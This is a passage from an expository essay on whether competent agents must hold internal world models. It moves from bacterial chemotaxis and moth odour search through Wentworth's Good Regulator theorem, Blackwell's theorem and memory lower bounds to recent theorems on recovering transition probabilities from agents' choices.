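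In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), the same group calculated how much information the random arrival of molecules contains. Cells use only about 1% of it and lose the rest to noise inside the cell, so the randomness of the arrivals is not what limits them. The published version, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026), keeps this conclusion.

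Whether the bacterium is nearly optimal depends on the standard, because it makes good use of the information that reaches its enzymes but poor use of the information at its surface. The loss slows its climb less than the 1% figure suggests. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), a simulated ideal cell that used all the information at its surface climbed only a few times as fast. Endres adds that cells may not need more information, though he wants detailed biochemical simulations to test this. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* offers other explanations for the loss. A cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, and better sensing may take more energy than it is worth. Cells that migrate in groups also create steep gradients, which are easy to follow without an accurate sensor.

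### Searching by smell

A moth looking for a mate can't follow a gradient in this way. Turbulence breaks a scent into separate patches, and the concentration can change by several orders of magnitude within centimetres. The moth may smell nothing for long periods even when it is on course, so its latest observation often contains little information.

A Bayesian searcher deals with this by keeping a probability for every place where the source might be. A grid of 100 by 100 cells requires 10,000 probabilities, all of which may change after each step. Smelling nothing is also evidence, because it makes nearby upwind positions less likely. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (2023), the goal is to find the policy that uses these probabilities to choose movements and reaches the source in the shortest average time. That policy is hard to compute, so many researchers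 use a simpler method called infotaxis, in which the searcher always takes the step that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. *Reactive Searching and Infotaxis in Odor Source Localization* reports failure rates close to zero in simulations, even without wind. The simulated searcher keeps going until it finds the source, though, so a low failure rate doesn't show that it is fast.

Kyrell Vann Verano, Emanuele Panizon and Antonio Celani tried the opposite approach in 2023. They gave a simulated searcher a few memory states and optimised the rules for moving between them. Verano (2024), in *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers*, describes what emerged as they added states:

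- With one state, the searcher can only react to what it smells at that moment.
- With two, it surges upwind after smelling something, and otherwise drifts back in a random walk.
- With three, the best controller surges upwind and then "casts", moving from side to side across the wind to find the scent again. Real moths do the same.
- With four, it combines patterns that appeared in the smaller controllers.

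Verano interprets the memory states as both a clock and a map. Three states can keep rough time because a controller can switch between them at random. If it has a one in ten chance of leaving a state at each step, it will stay there for ten steps on average. The state then roughly indicates how long ago the searcher last smelled anything and which part of a search pattern it is in.

Three states hold at most 1.6 bits, far less than a map of 10,000 probabilities. They can't preserve the whole posterior, so unlike the tiger counter, the controller can't be expected to be exactly optimal. ICTP (2023), the research institute in Trieste where the three researchers worked, emphasises that the model explains patterns seen in nature. That is evidence that insects could search well with little memory, but a search that looks like a moth's may still be slower than a Bayesian one. The controllers also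 had the advantage of rules built around a known average wind direction.

The memory can be a summary of recent observations instead of a few abstract states. In *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence*, a searcher summarises how strong the scent was and how often it appeared over a short recent period. It sorts these summaries into a few categories and learns which way to move in each. It needs no map of possible sources, because the strength and frequency of the scent together are a good guide to where the source is.

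### What makes these shortcuts work

In all four problems, the agent can replace a long history with a small summary. For the tiger, the net count is a sufficient statistic, so the agent loses nothing by keeping only that. For a ball in ordinary flight, the rate at which the tangent rises is nearly as good. No small summary captures a moth's history as well, so its shortcuts are only approximate.

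The summary works because the statistics of the world stay the same. Someone has to find out that hints are right 85% of the time, or natural selection has to tune a bacterium's response to the chemicals it usually meets. If the hints became less reliable, the five-state counter would still open a door once one side led by two hints. At 65% reliability, it would open the tiger's door more than a fifth of the time.

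Frequent feedback makes up for a poor memory because the agent can correct its errors as they occur. A fielder who misjudges the ball sees the error a moment later, and a bacterium that swims the wrong way soon tumbles and tries again. When feedback stops, as it does for a fielder who has to turn away from the ball, the agent has to rely on what it remembers. The agent in the tiger problem cannot correct a mistaken opening, so it gives up some reward to listen before it opens a door.

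The goal is also fixed before the evidence arrives. The fielder knows the task is to catch the ball, and can ignore everything about its flight that doesn't help with that. A fielder who had only followed the gaze rule couldn't work out afterward how high the ball had gone.

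## The argument that many possible tasks force a model

The fielder, the bacterium and the agent listening for the tiger each have one fixed task. An agent like the doctor instead learns its task only after its observations are gone. Wentworth's theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* covers this case. Under four conditions, the agent's memory must correspond one to one with the posterior. Conant and Ashby's original theorem was about a regulator's actions, not its memory.

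### The theorem and its proof

The theorem involves five variables:

- S is the system, meaning the facts that determine how well each action turns out.
- X is what the agent first observes.
- M is what the agent retains from X.
- Y is later information that fixes the task.
- R is the action, which the agent must choose using only M and Y.

In the coin example, S is the bias, X is the record of 100 flips, Y is the price of the ticket, and R is the choice to buy or decline. In the doctor example, X is the patient's medical history, M is what she still remembers of it that evening, and Y is the question from the pharmacist or the surgeon.

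The four conditions are:

- **Optimal choice.** The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility on every task.
- **Information in stages.** X arrives before Y, and the agent can't return to X once it has seen Y.
- **Costly storage.** M contains as little information as possible without making any choice worse.
- **A rich set of tasks.** For any two different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions.

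To keep the proof short, Wentworth also assumes that no two actions tie for best. Y determines the task but is not evidence about S. If it were, an agent that had kept the posterior could update it by Bayes' rule, as long as the new evidence was independent of the old given S.

Call the agent's list of actions, one for each possible task, its plan. The proof has four steps.

1. *Records with the same posterior lead to the same plan.* After a record x, the expected utility of action r on task y is Σ P(s | x) · u_y(r, s). The record affects this sum only through the posterior, so two records with the same posterior have the same best action on every task.
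2. *Records with different posteriors lead to different plans.* This follows directly from richness, because the best actions differ on at least one task.
3. *The memory determines the posterior.* When the task arrives, the agent has nothing left of X except M, so M fixes its plan. If two records leave the same M, they lead to the same plan and must have the same posterior.
4. *The posterior determines the memory.* Suppose two records had the same posterior but left different memories. The agent could use one memory state for both without changing any of its actions. Merging two states that both sometimes occur lowers the entropy of M, so the original memory wasn't as small as possible.

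The last two steps together give the one-to-one correspondence that the strict definition of an internal model requires. The penalty for storage matters only in the last step. Without that penalty, the agent's memory must still determine the posterior but may also contain other information.

We can check the richness condition on the coin. The posterior depends only on the number of heads, so there are 101 possible posteriors. The ticket is worth 59.8 cents after 60 heads and 60.8 cents after 61. An offer at 60.3 cents separates the two counts, because the agent should decline after 60 heads and buy after 61. One such price for each pair of neighbouring counts makes 100 prices, from about 1.5 cents to 98.5 cents, which together separate all 101 counts. No smaller set of prices would work, since each price separates only one neighbouring pair.

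A rich set of tasks exists for any system with a finite number of states. If two posteriors differ, they give some state different probabilities. If a ticket pays $1 when that state is the true one, and its price in dollars is between the two probabilities, it is worth buying under one posterior but not the other.

Sometimes a single task is rich. Suppose the agent has to state a probability q that the next flip will be heads. It then pays (1 − q)² dollars if the flip is heads and q² dollars if it is tails. If the agent's own probability of heads is p, its expected payment is

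p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. Each of the 101 counts therefore requires a different answer, and an agent that stored only its answer would have stored the posterior.

In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) works out what information an agent must keep for one fixed prediction task. Suppose the chance of "yes" is 55% in one case and 95% in another. An agent that loses points only for naming the less likely answer can treat the two cases alike, but an agent scored on its stated probabilities must distinguish them. Strictly proper scoring rules give the best expected score only to an agent that honestly reports its whole distribution, so a single task scored this way requires the agent to keep the whole distribution. How much an agent must keep therefore depends on how finely the best actions divide up the posteriors, and a single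 task with many actions can divide them as finely as many tasks with two actions each.

Sevetlidis also covers ties. An agent can merge two observations if some action is best for both, even if other actions are equally good for one of them. This is why the agent can merge 50 heads with a neighbouring count when all prices are in whole cents.

### Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians had connected posteriors with usefulness for every decision seventy years before Wentworth. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for any decision. He called a source of information an experiment, which can be anything that produces outcomes with definite probabilities in each state of the world.

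Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad. A good drug cures each patient with probability ¾ and a bad one with probability ¼. One experiment treats one patient, and another treats two. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, uses the same numbers to show that the value of information depends on the decision. If you only have to guess whether the drug is good, you will be right 75% of the time with either experiment, because when the two patients' results differ, the drug is again equally likely to be good or bad.

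Now suppose someone offers you, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the drug is good. After seeing one patient, you are at most 75% sure the drug is good, so you should never buy. With two patients, both recover 5/16 of the time, and when they do, you are 90% sure. Buying then gains you 10 cents on average, so the offer is worth about 3 cents to you before you see the results.

For any decision, treating two patients is at least as good as treating one, because you can ignore the second patient's outcome. More generally, suppose you can discard details of one experiment's outcomes, or add random noise to them, and get outcomes with the same probabilities as a second experiment's in every state. The lecture notes call the second experiment a garbling of the first. Anyone who has the first experiment can garble its outcome and then act as someone with the second would, so they can do at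 least as well on any decision.

Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. If one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the other must be a garbling of it. The reasoning resembles Wald's. If no amount of noise can turn the first experiment into the second, a flat surface separates the results achievable with the first from those of the second. The tilt of that surface gives utilities for a decision problem in which the second experiment does better. In 1951, Blackwell proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction with a new proof (Blackwell 1953, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*).

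*Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) also describes the theorem in terms of posteriors. The better experiment is the one whose posteriors are more spread out, meaning that the average of any convex function of them is at least as high. The highest expected utility available in a decision problem is a convex function of the posterior, because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. With the drug, someone who is 75% sure after one patient will be either 90% or 50% sure after the second. The average is still 75%, but the spread helps in a decision with a break-even point of 80%, because only the 90% posterior is above it.

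A memory is also an experiment, since each of its states has some probability of occurring in each state of the world. The full record of coin flips is at least as good as the count of heads for every decision, because the agent can work out the count from the record. An agent with only the count can create a fake record by putting that many heads in random positions, and the fake has the same probabilities as a real record whatever the bias. By Blackwell's theorem, the count is therefore at least as good as the record for every decision about the bias.

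The count is a *minimal sufficient statistic*, which the reference page *Sufficient Statistics* defines as a summary that is as informative as the data and can be computed from any other equally informative summary. The posterior always fits this definition, as the essay *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* points out, because it can be computed from any sufficient summary. Wentworth's conclusion that the smallest adequate memory is equivalent to the posterior is therefore familiar statistics. He adds an account of which demands on an agent would force it to have such a memory.

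Blackwell's theorem also applies when an agent doesn't have room for the full posterior. In many pairs of experiments, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses and the doctor can record only one bit. She could record whether it is the first illness, or whether it is the second. Each record is better for some decisions, and adding noise to one can't produce the other. She can't tell which bit is better to keep without knowing something about the decisions she will face.

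### When the requirement is large

An agent can face many different tasks and still need to store little information. The agent with the coin might face a million bets, on the next flip, the next ten flips, or whether the bias is above 0.7. With 101 memory states, or 6.66 bits, it can choose as well on all of them as it could with the full record of flips.

The requirement is large when the tasks concern many separate facts. Suppose an agent reads a list of 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. It gives the list back, and later someone asks about one of the facts. *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) describes the problem as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can't send only the bit Bob needs, because she doesn't know which one he will need. The agent is in Alice's position when it reads the list and in Bob's position when it is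 asked the question.

To answer every possible question correctly, the agent must keep all 1,000 bits. It can keep fewer if it may sometimes be wrong. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove that an agent that can answer a question about any one of n such facts with probability p of being right needs a memory of at least

(1 − H(p)) · n bits,

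where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p.

For the proof, we put all n questions to the same memory, although only one will actually be asked. Each answer is right with probability p, so hearing it leaves at most H(p) bits of uncertainty about that fact. Hearing all the answers therefore leaves at most n · H(p) bits of uncertainty about the whole list. There were n bits at the start, so the memory must hold at least the n − n · H(p) bits needed to remove the rest. The same bound applies if p is the agent's average accuracy over the whole list.

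| Chance of a right answer | Least memory for 1,000 facts (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 75% | 189 |
| 90% | 531 |
| 99% | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Each answer is a yes or no, so the action carries at most one bit of information, but the agent must retain at least 531 bits to be right 90% of the time.

An agent can reach 90% on average by storing 800 of the facts and guessing the other 200, which takes 800 bits. Ambainis and colleagues show that a shorter code exists. The agent starts with a fixed collection of lists, chosen so that every possible list of facts agrees with at least one of them in about 90% of its entries. It then stores only the number of the closest match. With some shuffling to spread the errors evenly over the facts, this takes about 600 bits by their formula. But the collection contains more than 10¹⁵⁰ lists, far too many to search for the closest match.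 An agent with limited time might do better with a code that takes more bits but less computation.

The bound of (1 − H(p)) · n also holds for quantum memory, as *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* proves. The proof for ordinary memory doesn't apply to quantum memory because it relies on answering every question from the same memory, and in a quantum memory, reading one fact can disturb the rest.

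A memory large enough to meet this requirement may not look much like a model. Because the facts are independent, knowing some of them doesn't help with the others, so the posterior after reading the list is the list itself. An agent that copies the list meets the theorem's requirement. A compact model is possible only when the facts are related. For example, if ten hidden yes-or-no causes determined all 1,000 facts, and the agent knew how, it could store ten bits and work out any answer.

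### If storage is cheap

An agent with plenty of memory can keep its raw data and wait for the task. This violates the third condition, so its memory needn't correspond one to one with the posterior. But the first three steps of the proof still apply, so its memory must determine the posterior. Sevetlidis calls a representation sufficient if it allows the best choice, and minimal if it also contains nothing unnecessary. Adding unnecessary information to a sufficient representation leaves it sufficient.

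The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the agent stores exactly the posterior, but not against the weaker claim that the agent has the information in the posterior. The weaker claim may be disappointing, since an agent can satisfy it just by keeping its old data. If storage takes few resources, success doesn't show that the agent had drawn any conclusions from its data before the question arrived.

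Expensive storage creates the opposite problem. The theorem assumes that the agent saves memory whenever it can do so without making worse choices, and never otherwise. An agent that had to pay for each bit would compare the payment with the benefit. In the example with the coin and random prices, the full count takes seven bits, and an agent with only two bits gains on average about a quarter of a cent less per offer. If each bit cost more than about a twentieth of a cent per offer, the agent would do better to keep two bits and accept some mistakes.

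### If the agent can look again

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that avoided obstacles without consulting a stored map. He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and includes every detail. A robot that can sense what it needs when it needs it therefore has little reason to store a model of the world.

In Wentworth's terms, a second look means Y carries information about S as well as the task. If the second look reveals S completely, the best action doesn't depend on what the agent saw the first time. No task then separates any two of the earlier posteriors, so the agent can leave its memory empty. Brooks's point is compatible with the theorem because it describes a case where the theorem's conditions fail.

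A few new flips after hearing the price reduce an agent's need to remember the original 100, but do not remove it. With six new flips, an agent that remembers none of the original ones gains an average of 15.6 cents per offer, the same as an agent that kept one well-chosen bit of information about the original 100. With ten new flips, the agent without memory gains 16.0 cents, compared with 16.6 for an agent that kept the full count.

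How far this helps depends on whether the agent can look again and what it loses by doing so. The doctor could phone her patient, unless the patient is unconscious. The agent in front of the two doors can listen for the tiger again, but it loses a point each time. An agent that can re-examine its world may need to remember only where to look. But no agent can look again at an event that left no trace, so one that is asked about the past may have to remember nearly everything.

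### If nobody can read the code

The theorem allows any one-to-one code, even a scrambled count of heads, so someone who examined the memory might find no sign of a probability in it. To learn what a system represents, researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read a particular variable from the system's internal state. Sevetlidis warns that a probe can fail because the information is missing, but also because the probe is too simple, had too few training examples, or was trained badly.

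Reading an agent's memory isn't enough to determine its posterior, which also depends on its prior. If the memory holds the number 60, the chance of heads on the next flip is 59.8% for an agent with a uniform prior, but 59.1% for the one that started out thinking the coin was probably close to fair.

A sceptic could also describe the memory as a list of intended actions. After 60 heads, the agent could store the instruction "buy below 59.8 cents" without forming an opinion about the coin. On a rich set of tasks, though, each posterior has its own plan, so the stored plan contains the same information as the posterior. The theorem doesn't determine whether to call this memory a belief or a disposition to act.

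The theorem also does not specify how the agent computes its memory and its action. A simple counter satisfies it, and so does a procedure that applies Bayes' rule after every flip. Wentworth describes his theorem as showing that the agent must use a model internally. This is right if "model" means a memory that holds the information in a posterior, but the theorem does not require the agent to perform Bayesian inference or simulate possible futures.

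### If the tasks leave things out

Few agents face a fully rich set of tasks. The doctor's colleagues will ask about allergies, medicines and bleeding, but hardly anyone will ask which of two harmless viruses the patient had as a child. If no task depends on which virus it was, two posteriors that differ only about the viruses lead to the same plan, and a doctor who stores as little as possible will merge them.

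An agent betting on a coin may also not need its full posterior. Suppose the number of flips varies, so that an agent might see one head in 2 flips or 50 in 100. In both cases the chance of heads on the next flip is exactly ½, so an agent that only bets on the next flip can forget how many flips it saw. But the two posteriors are very different, because after 100 flips the agent is much surer that the coin is nearly fair. A ticket that pays $1 if the next *two* flips are both heads is worth 30 cents after the 2 flips and about 25 cents after the 100. If someone might offer that ticket at 27 cents, the agent has to remember which record it saw to decide whether to buy.

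Without richness, the rest of the proof still shows that the smallest adequate memory corresponds one to one with the agent's plan. The agent therefore keeps a coarser version of the posterior, with only the distinctions some task requires.

The theorem also applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. An agent that treated 60 and 61 heads alike would lose less than a cent, and only on offers in a narrow range of prices, but the theorem wouldn't cover it. Agents that are good but not optimal therefore require a different argument.

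### What success is evidence for

The bound for separate facts is often more useful than Wentworth's theorem for judging a real agent, because it allows for mistakes. Suppose an observer shows an agent a list of 1,000 independent facts, then permanently removes its access to the list. The observer asks about 50 facts chosen at random, and the agent gets 45 right. An agent with an accuracy of 80% over the whole list would get 45 or more right less than 5% of the time, so the observer can be fairly confident that this agent's accuracy is at least 80%. If so, the bound implies that the agent retained at least 278 bits of information about the list. The observer doesn't have to assume that the agent is optimal, Bayesian or short of memory.

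This inference depends on how the observer sets the test. If the agent could predict the questions, it might have stored only the 50 answers. The answers must also be hard to guess. If one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, a doctor who always says "not allergic" will be right 90% of the time without remembering anything about any patient. And if the facts are related, the agent may need far fewer bits than the number of questions suggests, as with the million bets on the coin.

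A high score is evidence of how much the agent retained, but an agent with a copied list could score as high as one with a compact model. To show that an agent holds something equivalent to the posterior and little else, an observer also needs to know the size of its memory. If an agent with the coin makes the right choice at all 100 separating prices, whatever the number of heads, its memory must have at least 101 states. A seven-bit memory has at most 128 states, so an observer who knows the agent's memory is that size can conclude that it has very little room for anything except the count.

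## Agents that are competent but not optimal

Several theorems published since Wentworth's assume bounded regret instead of optimal choice, meaning the agent can fall short of the best possible performance by up to a stated amount. They show how much an observer could still learn about the world from the agent's choices.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the present state, so they ask only what it must know about how the world works. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the present state and the action. In the environments they consider, these probabilities never change, there are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

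### Goals with many steps

A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can also form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. For example, "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has a depth of two. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that is instructed either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of an either-or goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

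An agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, for every goal no deeper than n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) · best possible chance of success.

If the best possible robot would repair the machine or report it 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. The agent is therefore not penalized when a goal is hard for every agent. The definition requires competence but not coherent preferences.

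### How a choice measures a probability

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that involves pressing a green or a red button, then pushing the door ten times. The robot meets the goal if it presses green and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times.

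The robot can't influence how often the door opens, and it can always walk back for another push. Its only real decision is which button to press, and it must make that decision before the first push. It should press the button for the likelier alternative:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Red |
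| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Green |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Green |

The observer raises k from zero and finds that an optimal robot switches to green at three. Three must then be the median number of openings in ten pushes, so the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. The observer learns this without seeing the door or waiting for the robot to push it.

A robot that is merely competent can press the wrong button when the two alternatives are about equally likely. But pressing green at k = 2 would give it a 38.3% chance of success instead of 61.7%, which is 38% lower. That shortfall is too large for a robot with δ = 0.1, so it too must switch at three. A robot with δ = 0.4 might switch at two, which would make the observer's estimate less accurate.

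Each try adds two goals to the sequence (push the door, then end up on the right side of it), and the button adds one. A goal with 25 tries therefore has a depth of 51. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any transition with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.053 at a depth of 201. An observer who started with no idea of P and learned it to within 0.053 would gain a little over three bits about that one transition. By comparison, the single optimal policy in Harwood and colleagues' 20-state world gave about a fortieth of a bit per entry in the transition table.

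Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, but if it maintains that standard up to a depth of 1,801, the error bound is again 0.053. Halving this bound requires four times the depth.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the possible error at a depth of 201 is 0.0105, which is larger than P. An agent can be competent by this standard and still not know that a one-in-a-hundred accident is possible.

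### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about an agent whose goals are always to be in one of certain states at the next step. The agent takes the action most likely to achieve each goal. They prove that its policy doesn't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

For example, if all actions in a world have the same effects, every action is equally good for every immediate goal, so whatever this agent chooses is optimal. That is true whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so we can't tell from the agent's choices how often it opens.

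Harwood and colleagues found that an optimal policy carries information about the world even when the agent plans only one step ahead. The two results are compatible. Learning that a push is more likely than a pull to open the door rules out half of the possible pairs of probabilities, so it provides one bit of information if either order was equally likely beforehand. But it doesn't limit either probability on its own, since the two could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%.

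In this setting, the theorem separates goals that a shortcut can handle from goals that require a model. A ranking of actions is enough for immediate goals, just as a thermostat needs only a rule for switching the heater. It isn't enough for the goals with buttons, because both alternatives involve pushing the same door and the robot has to know how often pushing works.

### A test on simulated agents

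Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount of experience, the researchers trained ten agents on different random data. They then used a simpler set of either-or goals to estimate the transition probabilities, and compared these estimates with the true ones. The average errors include:

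| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. Agents that could handle goals four times as deep therefore had about half the error.

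In practice, a low average failure rate was enough for this to happen. The agents failed some goals completely at every level of experience and every depth, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

For any one agent, deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. The remaining error probably came from the agent's limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, it had tried each action about 100 times in each state, and an estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

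The agents were built to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them, but the recovery method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, even from an agent that violates the theorem's assumptions. It gives no evidence that an agent designed without a model would acquire one. Researchers have looked for acquired models by probing trained networks.

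### When the environment changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must keep choosing well after someone changes its environment. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise in the changed environment first. They prove that low regret across a large set of changes requires an approximate causal model, a network that records which variables influence which others and with what probabilities.

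Suppose a sailor should stay in harbour whenever the chance of a storm is above 50%. A low barometer reading usually comes before a storm. One morning the sailor hears that a child has pushed the needle down. A sailor who knew only that low readings and storms go together would stay ashore, but one who knew that the weather moves the needle, and not the reverse, would ignore the reading.

An observer can measure this knowledge by describing a mixture of two changes. With probability q a storm is certain, and otherwise a child pushes the needle down. If storms come on 30% of days and the needle doesn't affect them, the chance of a storm is

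q + 0.3 · (1 − q),

which reaches 50% when q is 2/7, or about 29%. A sailor who switches from sailing to staying at that point is acting as if pushing the needle leaves the chance of a storm at 30%. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many switching points like this to recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's utility, including links between variables the agent never observes.

When the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may also miss weak influences. Conversely, an agent with a nearly correct causal model can use it to choose with low regret after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To keep judging patients' risks well without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects their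 diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

An agent that isn't told what has changed needs at least as much knowledge as one that is, because the informed agent could always ignore the announcement. Telling the agent, though it may seem artificial, is therefore a less serious restriction than the size of the set of changes, which must include interventions on every relevant variable, even ones as outlandish as a guaranteed storm. The result also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects only how widely the agent's results vary and not their average.

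The proof also assumes that the agent's action doesn't alter the environment, just as the sailor's decision doesn't alter the weather. Richens and Everitt expected that others could relax this assumption, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension to sequences of decisions.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

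A robot that chose between the buttons by tossing a coin would press the better button half the time, which would give it at least half the best possible chance of success. An agent with δ = ½ may therefore know nothing about the door, so Cifuentes requires δ to be below ½. The error still shrinks towards zero as the number of tries grows, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

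He also shows that the probabilities can be inferred from much simpler goals. "Exactly three openings in ten pushes" covers 120 different orders of events, and an agent might find such a goal hard to interpret. Cifuentes's goals have only two alternatives, such as one opening or four failures in a row. A robot that knows the door opens 30% of the time would choose the opening, since four failures in a row have a chance of 0.7⁴ = 24%. If the alternative were three failures in a row, which have a chance of 34%, it would choose the failures. From these two choices, we can infer that the door opens between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. With these goals, the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

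The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The theorem defines goals in terms of the true states, so the robot can satisfy a goal about a door without seeing the door. If it moves at random for long enough, it will push the door ten times by accident. Since there is no penalty for taking longer, moving at random is as good as any other method. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and that knowledge is the same as before.

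The result depends heavily on the details of the framework. Cifuentes points out that it might fail if the agent had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because an agent in a world where everything looks alike can achieve every possible goal about appearances without knowing anything about the transitions.

### Regret on bets

A single failure rate that covers every goal is a strict standard. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that isn't optimal and chooses by the present state alone will fail any such standard at some depth, because small mistakes compound. For example, if an agent always uses an action that works 89% of the time when another works 90% of the time, its chance of 63 successes in a row is less than half the best possible chance.

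*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses average regret instead, which allows an agent to fail badly on some tasks if it does well on most. In each task, the agent bets on whether it would observe a particular outcome after a certain series of actions, and succeeds if it is right.

Let the outcome's probability be ½ + m or ½ − m, so that m measures how far the bet is from a coin toss. The better side wins with probability ½ + m and the worse side with probability ½ − m. If the agent takes the worse side with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

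w · 2m / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For an outcome with a probability of 80%, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An agent with an average regret of 0.075 on bets at least this clear can therefore take the wrong side at most 10% of the time. We can infer much less from regret when bets are nearly even, because choosing the wrong side of a 51% bet adds almost no regret.

This approach also gives an average version of the 2025 theorem, which applies to agents like those in the experiment that fail some goals completely. But part of the error bound no longer shrinks with depth. If the average regret is 5%, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.05, however many tries the goals involve.

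### What a competent agent must remember

The same reasoning applies to memory when the agent can't see the whole state. The agent that listens for a tiger behind one of two doors might hear three hints for the left, or three for the right followed by one for the left. The latest hint is the same, but the probability that the tiger is on the left is 99.5% in the first case and 3% in the second. Now the agent has to bet on whether opening the left door would reveal the tiger. If it remembers only the latest hint, it must bet the same way in both cases, so one of its bets will go against the odds.

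Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this. It considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation. A bet separates two histories if the probability of its outcome is above even odds by at least γ after one and below even odds by at least γ after the other. With γ = 0.3, that means at least 80% after one and at most 20% after the other. Suppose that, for a random pair of histories and a random bet, there is a 20% chance that the bet separates the histories but the agent's memory is the same for both.

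In each such case, the agent's chances of betting wrongly after the two histories add up to one. A wrong bet has a regret of at least 0.75, so the average over the two histories is at least 0.375. Multiplying by 20% gives a total average regret of at least

0.2 · 0.375 = 0.075.

Conversely, an observer who measures the agent's regret over such pairs as 0.03 can conclude that the agent confuses clearly different histories in at most 8% of these draws.

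Nayebi's conclusion is weaker than Wentworth's, but it still holds when the agent makes mistakes. It allows an agent to merge 60 heads with 61, since no clear bet distinguishes them, and to keep any amount of useless information. If we also assume that two agents merge all histories for which the same clear bets are correct, and that their regret on those bets approaches zero, then each agent's memory can be translated into the other's. Both memories record which clear bets to take, and this record can contain much less information than the posterior.

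Nayebi also concludes that an agent whose circumstances shift must keep track of which condition it is in, if the right bet depends on the condition and the latest observation doesn't reveal it. He compares the variables that do this to basic functional elements of emotion. The theorem supports only a modest version of the comparison, because a variable that records whether it is summer or winter would also qualify.

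### From the likelier side to the probability

Bets at even odds show which outcome an agent thinks is more likely, but not how much more likely. Nayebi proves this with a world that produces either endless zeros or endless ones. If the probability of zeros, r, is greater than ½, the best bet is always on zeros, whether r is 51% or 99%. An observer could therefore ask an optimal agent about every possible outcome without learning the value of r.

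To find the probability, the observer has to vary the alternative to the bet. In Nayebi's next theorem, the agent can either bet on the outcome or enter a lottery with a known chance of winning. It should bet if the outcome is more likely than winning the lottery. The observer offers K lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning and estimates the outcome's probability as the share of lotteries the agent turns down.

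With ten lotteries, the chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, like the ten ticket prices in the coin example. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the chance of another head is 59.8%. An optimal agent would turn down the six lotteries up to 55% and enter the other four, giving an estimate of 60%. In general, the average squared error is at most

2 · (average regret) + 1 / (4K²).

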